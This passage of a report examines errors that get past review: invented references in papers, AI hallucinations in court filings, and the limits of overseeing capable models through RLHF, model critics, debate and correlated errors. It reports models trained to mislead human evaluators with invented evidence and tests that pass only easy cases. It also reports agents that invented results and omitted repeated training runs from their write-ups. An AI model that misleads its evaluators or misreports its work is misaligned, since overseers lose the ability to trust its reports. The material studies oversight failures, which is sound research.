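A reference that fails all these searches may still be real, since no catalogue is complete. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the increase. Suppose 0.5% of references had no match before 2023 and 0.8% have none now. Of a million references today, 8,000 would have no match, and the method would attribute 3,000 of them to AI without identifying which ones.

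The audit separates peer-reviewed papers from preprints, which authors post before peer review. PubMed Central holds journal articles, and the other three collections hold preprints.

| Collection | Peer-reviewed | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | No | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | No | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | No | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Yes | 0.27% | 8,140 |

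By these figures, about 64% of the invented references were in peer-reviewed articles. The rate for those articles fell between those for bioRxiv and arXiv, but the collections cover different fields, so the comparison can't show how much peer review helped.

The annual total assumes that the trends up to August continued until December. It is otherwise probably too low, because the researchers accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented title that several authors had copied could pass. They also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them, so a reviewer who searches for an invented paper may increasingly find something that looks like a record of it.

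Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references through to publication. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. The comparison leaves out preprints that never reached a journal, including any that reviewers rejected because of their references, so reviewers may catch more than this suggests. But authors may have removed some of the other 14.7% themselves.

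An editor can't use an estimate of this kind to identify which papers to correct, but Zhao and colleagues cite two investigations that looked for individual cases. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, reported 100 hallucinations in papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) reported about 300 papers with hallucinated references at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. These papers passed review even though reviewers for these conferences know better than most people that language models invent sources.

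Lack of expertise is therefore an unlikely explanation. The reviewers probably didn't look the references up, or looked up too few. The audit found that invented references were spread thinly over many papers, which makes spot checks unreliable. If a paper has 50 references and two are invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random will miss both inventions with probability

(45 × 44) / (50 × 49) ≈ 0.81

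A reviewer who looked up all 50 would probably find both. Software can now do most of that work. The retrieval checkers described earlier do it for a few claims at a time.

### Mistakes in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human* (December 2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues searched for other kinds of error in a random sample of 2,500 papers from the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. GPT-5 read each paper and listed objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid proofs and claims that contradicted the reported results. A second GPT-5 pass removed the flags it judged false.

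The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The table shows the distribution of the flags and the checker's detection rates on 90 errors that the researchers planted in copies of five of their own papers.

| Where the mistake appears | Share of flagged mistakes | Detection rate on planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and formulas | 54.0% | 66.7% |
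| Text | 31.4% | 55.9% |
| Tables and figures | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Cross-references | 5.3% | 53.8% |

The researchers examined all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They rated 86 of those as potentially substantive, meaning that the mistake could change a result or its interpretation, or seriously confuse a reader. Every paper in the sample had at least one flag that the checker considered substantive, so the figures may not hold for the other papers. The researchers were also judging their own system's output, although wishful thinking is less likely to affect judgments about errors in formulas than judgments about a paper's importance.

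The checker caught 60% of the planted errors overall. If that rate and the 83.2% both apply to the whole collection, the true number of mistakes per paper is about

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

That is only a rough figure, since planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

The categories describe where a mistake appears, and "mathematics and formulas" includes typing errors as well as invalid derivations, so the 54% doesn't mean that over half of the mistakes were reasoning errors. One flag in that category concerns a misapplied principle in a 2021 paper's attempted proof that a type of neural network never gives two different graphs the same output. The network pools the values attached to certain points in the graph. The proof goes from equal outputs to the conclusion that the two graphs have the same points, with the same value at each. But equal outputs show only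 that the two collections of values match, much as two classes can have the same set of exam marks without having the same pupils.

A plain factual error also passed review. A 2018 paper gave the size of a well-known dataset as 30 million pairs of sentences or words, when it had about 0.3 million. GPT-5 had no search tool, so it recognised the mistake from its training, and it could have identified an invented reference only from memory.

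Flagged mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The increase remained when the researchers limited the check to the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't explain it. Authors may be making more mistakes, or overworked reviewers may be catching fewer, but published papers alone don't show which.

In the 100 papers that Bianchi and colleagues sampled from NeurIPS 2025, the checker flagged about 590 mistakes. GPTZero, which counted invented references, reported 100 hallucinations in papers from the same conference. The two searches used different methods on different sets of papers, and nobody knows how many mistakes of either kind the submitted papers contained or how many the reviewers removed. The counts are therefore weak evidence of which kind reviewers are worse at catching.

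### AI errors in court filings

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public legal database that covers several kinds of error. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

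That total doesn't separate invented cases from misrepresented real ones, but most entries have tags that do. The table counts the tags on the 50 most recent decisions that Charlotin had listed by 30 May 2026. An entry can have more than one tag, and two of the 50 had none.

| Kind of error | Cases with this tag | Cases with only this tag |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case, law or document | 42 | 12 |
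| Misrepresented source | 28 | 1 |
| False quotation | 14 | 4 |

Invented cases were also the most common error in earlier counts. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found them more often than misrepresented precedents or false quotations among 719 incidents. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* found invented cases or citations in 91% of 342 American cases up to October 2025, though the analysis appears to be a student project.

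The second column of the table shows that courts found misrepresented sources in more than half of the cases, but in 26 of those 28 cases they also found something invented. AI drafts may tend to contain both errors, or an invented case may make a judge or an opponent read the rest of the filing more carefully. The inclusion rule also matters. A lawyer who overstates a real precedent may simply be careless or aggressive, so a court that finds no invented case has little reason to suspect AI, and without that suspicion the decision won't enter the database.

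#### Who found the errors

The database doesn't record who first noticed each error, so there is no reliable breakdown by type. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers in which opposing counsel, the court or both had identified the errors. In a New York foreclosure case described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, opposing lawyers found that a brief cited six nonexistent cases. The appeal papers turned out to contain 23 fake citations in total and many misrepresentations.

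Opposing lawyers miss invented cases too. According to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, judges have admonished lawyers for failing to notice or report fake citations in the other side's filings. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI in *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California case from May 2026 in which the appeal court reversed the judgment.

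Many of the filings had no professional reviewer before they reached the court. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American cases in the database on 12 October 2026. Self-represented litigants were responsible in 885, and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases are better evidence of failed review, because a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for checking its citations.

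#### Errors that survive a correction

Even after someone exposes a fabrication, the reasoning that depended on it can remain. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court that a brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The opposing lawyer admitted using AI and filed a correction the next day. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) reports that the new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) adds that the lawyer then insisted that the legal propositions were accurate and the authorities real.

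The lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supported. The court called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill AI. Both corrections dealt with what a search could expose. Someone who checked only that the remaining cases existed would have found nothing wrong with either filing.

#### The decline in 2026

Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and had found 117 for the fourth by late November. He told Robert that the decline was mainly due to better AI models and tools, and that he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem because there are so few cases.

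The evidence on models is less clear. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had been the free default in ChatGPT. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from about 25% with the early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Later models may well do better. The study didn't count real cases cited for the wrong point, so we can't tell from it whether that error has become more or less common.

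The decline may have other causes. Charlotin is still adding decisions, so the counts for the latest quarters may grow. Judges may also have stopped commenting on an error they now see often. The errors may be changing too. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If models now invent fewer cases but misstate as many real ones as before, the quarterly counts will fall faster than the total number of errors.

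### Why fabrications dominate the records

An error enters a record of this kind only after someone has caught it. The number of errors of each type in the record is therefore

recorded = written × P(passes review) × P(found later)

Suppose lawyers miss 100 invented cases and 400 misrepresented real ones in their own filings. If opponents and judges later find 80% of the invented cases and 10% of the misrepresented ones, the record will contain 80 invented cases and 40 misrepresented ones. Anyone who took those counts at face value would conclude that invented cases were twice as common, although four times as many misrepresented cases had passed review.

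Those numbers are hypothetical, but the last factor is probably higher for fabrications, since a search can expose them. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One described legal research tools that gave reasonable-sounding answers and often cited real cases that didn't support them.

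The way people search for cases adds to the imbalance. A news report reposted by Currier describes lawyers who help Charlotin by setting up alerts for phrases such as "fabricated cases" and "nonexistent cases". No alert would pick out a judge's statement that a precedent "does not support the proposition", because ordinary decisions use that language every day.

Some errors also go unreported because the person best placed to notice them benefits from them. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Opposing lawyers have good reason to expose an invented case but little reason to point out a concession that helps their own client, so the client harmed by the concession may lose without learning why.

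In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students to describe AI hallucinations they had seen. Incorrect or nonexistent sources were the most common problem, making up nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about specific problems, followed by invented information. They think this "likely reflects detection bias rather than actual frequency", because students can check sources more easily than reasoning.

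Their explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by measuring which errors the students had missed. The question may also have influenced the answers, since someone asked for an example of a "hallucination" is likely to think of an invented source before a weak argument. However, the explanation fits how the students detected errors. More than half of their comments about detection said that something looked wrong, such as an illogical or irrelevant answer, and a plausible reasoning error would rarely look wrong.

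The two studies of scientific papers avoid part of this problem, because the researchers examined papers whether or not anyone had complained about them. But Zhao and colleagues could detect only references whose titles don't exist, and they say that real references cited for claims they don't support are more common and harder to detect. Bianchi and colleagues could find only errors that GPT-5 recognised. Neither group could count the errors of each type that reviewers had already caught, which the comparison also requires.

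### Estimating the errors that nobody found

If two reviewers check the same work independently, the overlap between their findings roughly indicates how many errors they both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of errors that the two reviewers find, and m the number that both find. The second reviewer has found m of the first reviewer's n₁ errors. If that reviewer is equally good at finding all the others, then m/n₁ = n₂/N, where N is the total number of errors. Rearranging gives the standard estimate:

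N = n₁n₂/m

Suppose a set of AI drafts contains 50 fabrications and 50 misapplied principles. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching any given fabrication and a 20% chance of catching any given misapplied principle. On average, a reviewer will miss 10 fabrications and 40 misapplied principles.

| Kind of error | Present | Found by each reviewer | Found by both | Found by at least one | Missed by both |
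|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 50 | 40 | 32 | 48 | 2 |
| Misapplied principle | 50 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 32 |
| All errors | 100 | 50 | 34 | 66 | 34 |

The estimate for all errors is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. Since the reviewers have found 66, they would conclude that about eight remain, but 34 remain, and 32 of those are misapplied principles. Fabrications would also make up 73% of the errors they found, although the drafts contained equal numbers of fabrications and misapplied principles.

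The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Here, both reviewers find most of the easy errors, so their lists overlap heavily and they appear to have found nearly everything.

Calculating each kind separately solves the problem in this example. The estimate is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 for fabrications and 10 × 10 / 2 = 50 for misapplied principles. But the second estimate depends on an overlap of just two errors. By chance, the overlap could have been one, giving an estimate of 100, or three, giving about 33. An organisation would need a large set of reviewed drafts to reliably estimate the number of errors its reviewers seldom catch.

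Separate estimates also fail if the reviewers miss the same kinds of errors, like the 260 readers of the stem-cell study who all overlooked the impossible patient. Suppose that neither reviewer can recognise 30 of the 50 misapplied principles, and that each has an even chance of catching any of the other 20. Each reviewer still finds ten, but they now have five in common, so the estimate is 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. They have found 15 between them, so they would believe that five were left, when there are actually 35.

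## Oversight of models that may outperform their reviewers

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate sample answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve a wrong answer because they missed its flaw, training makes similar answers more likely.

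### What repeated filtering leaves behind

The simplest form of this selection is a filter, in which reviewers discard every draft they flag and keep the rest. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people missed 60.6% of omissions and 33.7% of fabrications. Suppose reviewers with those miss rates examine 1,000 drafts with one omission each and another 1,000 with one fabrication each, in three independent rounds.

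| Rounds of review | Omissions left | Fabrications left | Omissions per fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 606 | 337 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 367 | 114 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 223 | 38 | 5.8 |

Each round multiplies the ratio by 0.606/0.337, so after three rounds it has grown by

(0.606 / 0.337)³ ≈ 5.8

The filter is well worth having because it removes 87% of the faulty drafts. But omissions make up 85% of the remaining errors, and a fourth reviewer with the same skill would catch only 43% of those errors, compared with 53% for the first reviewer.

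Real rounds aren't independent, because reviewers often overlook the same omissions. This can make the ratio of omissions to fabrications larger or smaller. If every reviewer missed the same errors of both kinds, the second and third rounds would remove nothing and the ratio would stay at 1.8. If every reviewer missed the same omissions but this wasn't true of fabrications, 606 omissions and 38 fabrications would remain, a ratio of about 16.

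Unlike filtering, training can also make a model more accurate, which reduces errors of every kind, or produce errors that were not in the original drafts. The arithmetic is a reason to expect hard-to-spot errors to become a larger share of the total, but it can't be used to predict how much larger.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affected reviewers. They used two open 7-billion-parameter models, which are very small by current standards, so the experiment is an early demonstration, not an estimate of how often today's models mislead people.

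In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through a freelancing site had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a solution to a difficult problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

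Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

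| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Mistaken verdicts overall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the answers were right. In the first row, people judging the trained model did worse than chance.

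The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward made the answers more misleading, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

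#### How the wrong answers changed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Its earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but the later ones were more convincing. One evaluator cited the model's made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing as a reason to agree with it. The model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer.

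An argument from the original model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. After training, the model's arguments tended to stay consistent, and its confusions of cause and effect were subtler.

The original model's faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's faulty programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the problem's full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests.

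Wen and colleagues didn't count each kind of error, so their experiment can't show whether training replaced fabrications with reasoning errors. Their examples suggest that training made both more plausible. A fabrication can win approval from an evaluator who has three minutes to check 4,000 words. If the evaluators had used software to compare every quotation with the passage, training would presumably have discouraged invented quotations, but a subtle causal fallacy would still have won approval.

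An automated classifier also did little better than chance at detecting flawed programs from Wen and colleagues' model. In earlier research, a similar classifier had detected such programs almost perfectly, but it was trained on the internal activity of a model deliberately built to write flawed code when its prompt contained a certain trigger. A method that detects deliberately planted faults may therefore miss faults that ordinary training produces.

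### Critiques written by models

If people can't find the flaws unaided, another model might point them out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to comment on faults in code written by ChatGPT. To create difficult examples, they asked contractors to insert subtle bugs and check that a model critic missed each one at least once in three attempts.

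CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, who had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent 50 minutes on a review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in specialist knowledge, such as how a particular software library works, and third to the difficulty of the bugs. If that ranking is right, some of the benefit came simply because CriticGPT commented on more of the code.

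#### Invented faults

The critic also invented at least one bug in its comments on a short encryption program. Across the experiments, critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, and longer critiques contained more of both. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that let them choose between longer and shorter critiques, but they didn't know which balance of real and invented bugs would lead to the best training data.

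Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments could delete the bad ones. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the model's own critiques, though more than the unaided human ones. A programmer can often dismiss an invented bug by running the code, but an invented objection to a legal argument would take longer, like the false mathematical flags described earlier.

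#### Planted and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT itself had produced and a contractor had already caught. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on these bugs, compared with more than 80% on inserted bugs.

Neither the natural bugs nor the inserted ones represent the errors that reviewers most need help with. The natural bugs were easier to spot and less severe, since a person had already found every one. The inserted bugs were harder to spot, but people had chosen them, and a model might make different mistakes. CriticGPT trained mostly on inserted bugs and learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among them. A critic trained on planted fabrications could likewise become worse at reporting misapplied principles.

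In a third test, closer to the errors people miss, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, they showed its critique to a second contractor, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and its critiques may have swayed the contractors, so the difference isn't purely a gain in detection. Still, it suggests that some errors the first contractor missed were recognisable once pointed out.

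In a test on very hard problems, contractors saw two solutions to a competition programming problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. Comments from an early critic model didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspected that this was because they had sampled many solutions to each problem to find a pair that people struggled to tell apart, but only one critique of each solution. Current models are much better at such problems, but the same imbalance can recur whenever a developer uses far more computing power to produce an answer than to check it.

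### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides who wins. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to search the whole argument. If one model cites an invented trial, its opponent can say that the trial doesn't exist. If the model confuses a test's sensitivity with the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, the opponent can point to that step, and the judge only has to understand that step.

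Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions, and adapted the rules to counter several tricks. A debater could change the meaning of a claim partway through, so they let opponents question a saved copy of the debater that had not seen the later exchanges, and quote any inconsistency. A debater could also make a series of true claims that together implied something misleading, so they let the opponent challenge whether the claims as a whole supported the answer.

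Those changes target contradictions and faulty inferences from true facts. They did not solve what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem.

#### When nobody can find the flaw

An obfuscated argument reaches a conclusion that both debaters know is wrong. It has many steps, only a few of which are flawed, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument, so the judge can't easily tell the flawed argument from the sound one.

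Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime although nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it must be prime. At least one of those claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find the error therefore means little. They found it harder to rule out similar arguments about physics.

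In this example, one of the two statements is false, but the inference from them is sound. A false fact can therefore be as hard to expose as a bad inference if the calculation needed to check it is infeasible.

A debater can build a plausible argument for a wrong answer by repeatedly picking supporting claims that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that each have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. About five out of ten such claims will be false, and the debater doesn't need to know which. The chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand.

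As with invented references, spot checks are unlikely to find a few flaws scattered through a long argument. The two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped were also long, and the debaters had identified around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too demanding.

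They concluded that debate can justify trust in an argument only if the argument is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few of them. Earlier mathematical results were more hopeful, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, a judge with limited time could reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. When the debaters are also limited, the corresponding class is MA, the problems for which an efficient judge can verify a written proof using random checks.

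Writing everything out for the judge isn't a general solution. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation may be short in a form an AI system can judge, but too long for that system even to write out in a form a human can judge. Debate is meant to avoid this problem by examining only one path through the longer version, so it can miss a hidden flaw.

#### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

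*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

Suppose a dishonest prover hides one false claim among 100, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator can give every claim a 99% chance of being true. The prover can't gain by challenging any of those estimates, because 99% is also its own best estimate for each claim. But together the estimates imply that one claim is probably false, so the judge has no good reason to accept the conclusion, even though neither model can locate the flaw.

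The method's guarantee covers only stable arguments, meaning those in which small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. If an argument depends on 100 claims and all of them are true, a dishonest estimator could still put each at 99%. Each estimate would be only one point too low, which is hard to expose, but together they would cast doubt on a sound conclusion. A diagnosis that rests on several independent findings may be stable, but a long chain of reasoning in which every step must hold may not be. A single omission or misapplied principle does the most damage in such a chain.

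This is close to the limit Barnes and Christiano described, since they also thought debate could handle arguments that survive a few flaws. The paper proves its guarantee for debaters that play well under its rules. The proof doesn't establish how many legal, medical or scientific arguments are stable, or whether training would produce such debaters.

### Errors that models share

Critiques and debate both depend on one model noticing what another gets wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

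The models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so for models that were individually accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that similarity between capable models weakens oversight. Its measure of similarity includes correct answers as well as errors, and how much probability models give each option.

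A modest overlap in the errors two models miss can remove much of the benefit of a second checker. If two models each miss 20% of errors independently, 4% of errors will get past both. If the second model misses half of the errors that the first missed, 10% will get past both.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that its measure is ambiguous, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and accurate models may favour those. Two good models could therefore agree on such an answer without sharing any deeper confusion. Reviewing an answer is also a different task from producing one, so a model that would choose the wrong formula itself might still recognise the error when an opponent explains it.

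Overlap between models' errors should matter most when the checker cannot consult outside sources. If several models invent the same package name, a registry search can still expose it. But if two models have both learned the false rule that larger aircraft need larger fuel reserves, neither will correct the other unless one of them looks up the actual rule. Using a checker from a different developer should reduce the overlap, though this may become less effective as models improve if greater accuracy itself makes their errors more similar.

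### Flaws in AI-run research

Research is a demanding test for reviewers because nobody has the right answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the questions, and they reviewed the agents' work. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments.

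The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had many of the same problems.

#### A conclusion that didn't follow

One question was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none of them helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". He agreed from his own experience that those signals don't work, but he rejected the inference that because a few had failed, none could work.

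It didn't take an expert to notice this flaw. The agent's own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, had objected that failures with six hand-designed statistics did not establish the general claim. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviews also raised many of the authors' other criticisms, including that the second paper, on controlling language models' personality traits, used hand-picked examples.

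The agents failed later, when they had to act on the reviews. They narrowed their claims and added caveats but never started again with a better design. The AI reviews also mixed the most serious flaws with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The experts contributed mainly by judging which flaws made the papers unpublishable. The agent's internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but it usually returned a "weak reject", a milder verdict than the experts'. Both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether that reviewer would have recognised a good one.

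Some criticisms depended more on knowledge of the field. Nguyen recognised the paper's proposed test as either a method already published by other researchers or part of another such method. He also noticed that the main text and an appendix described the test in incompatible ways, which a non-specialist might have taken for two descriptions of the same procedure. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality traits, pointed out that it lacked a comparison with a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. To notice that omission, a reader has to know which comparisons such an experiment needs.

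Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subsidiary agent invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers' work, caught all five, and none reached the final papers. Five cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and the researchers could count only the ones they found in the logs. The main agent could compare these reports with results, but it had no such reference for deciding whether a handful of failed signals justified a general conclusion.

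#### True statements that left out the reruns

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to disguise their results. Owen and Bye (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which reports an experiment for the research group Epoch AI. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique that could match a recent human technique neither had seen. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and adjusting for the extra time reduced the figure to 15%.

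Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score more likely to occur by chance. Suppose a useless change leaves the average score at 50, and individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will score about 53 on average. Someone who reports the 53 is reporting a real result, but another run would be expected to score 50.

The models' transcripts showed that they recognised the effect. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described techniques at length without making clear that these techniques did little or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye concluded that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", and this report classes their main faults as omissions.

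The two studies suggest how much a reviewer would need in order to find each flaw.

| Flaw | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| A helper agent's invented result | The experiment's recorded output |
| A general conclusion from a few failures | Careful reading of the argument |
| A "new" test that others had published | Knowledge of earlier research |
| A missing comparison | Knowledge of how such experiments should work |
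| A score inflated by repeated runs | The full run history, or fresh runs |
| A technique that contributes little | A run with the technique removed |

Newer models did better on Epoch's task, but their reports had similar gaps. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of the human technique. It had probably seen that technique in training, but its report didn't mention the source. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, although the change added little to its score. Owen and Bye could examine the models' reasoning and code as well as their reports. A reviewer who receives only the finished paper would have to ask for those records or pay to run the experiments again.
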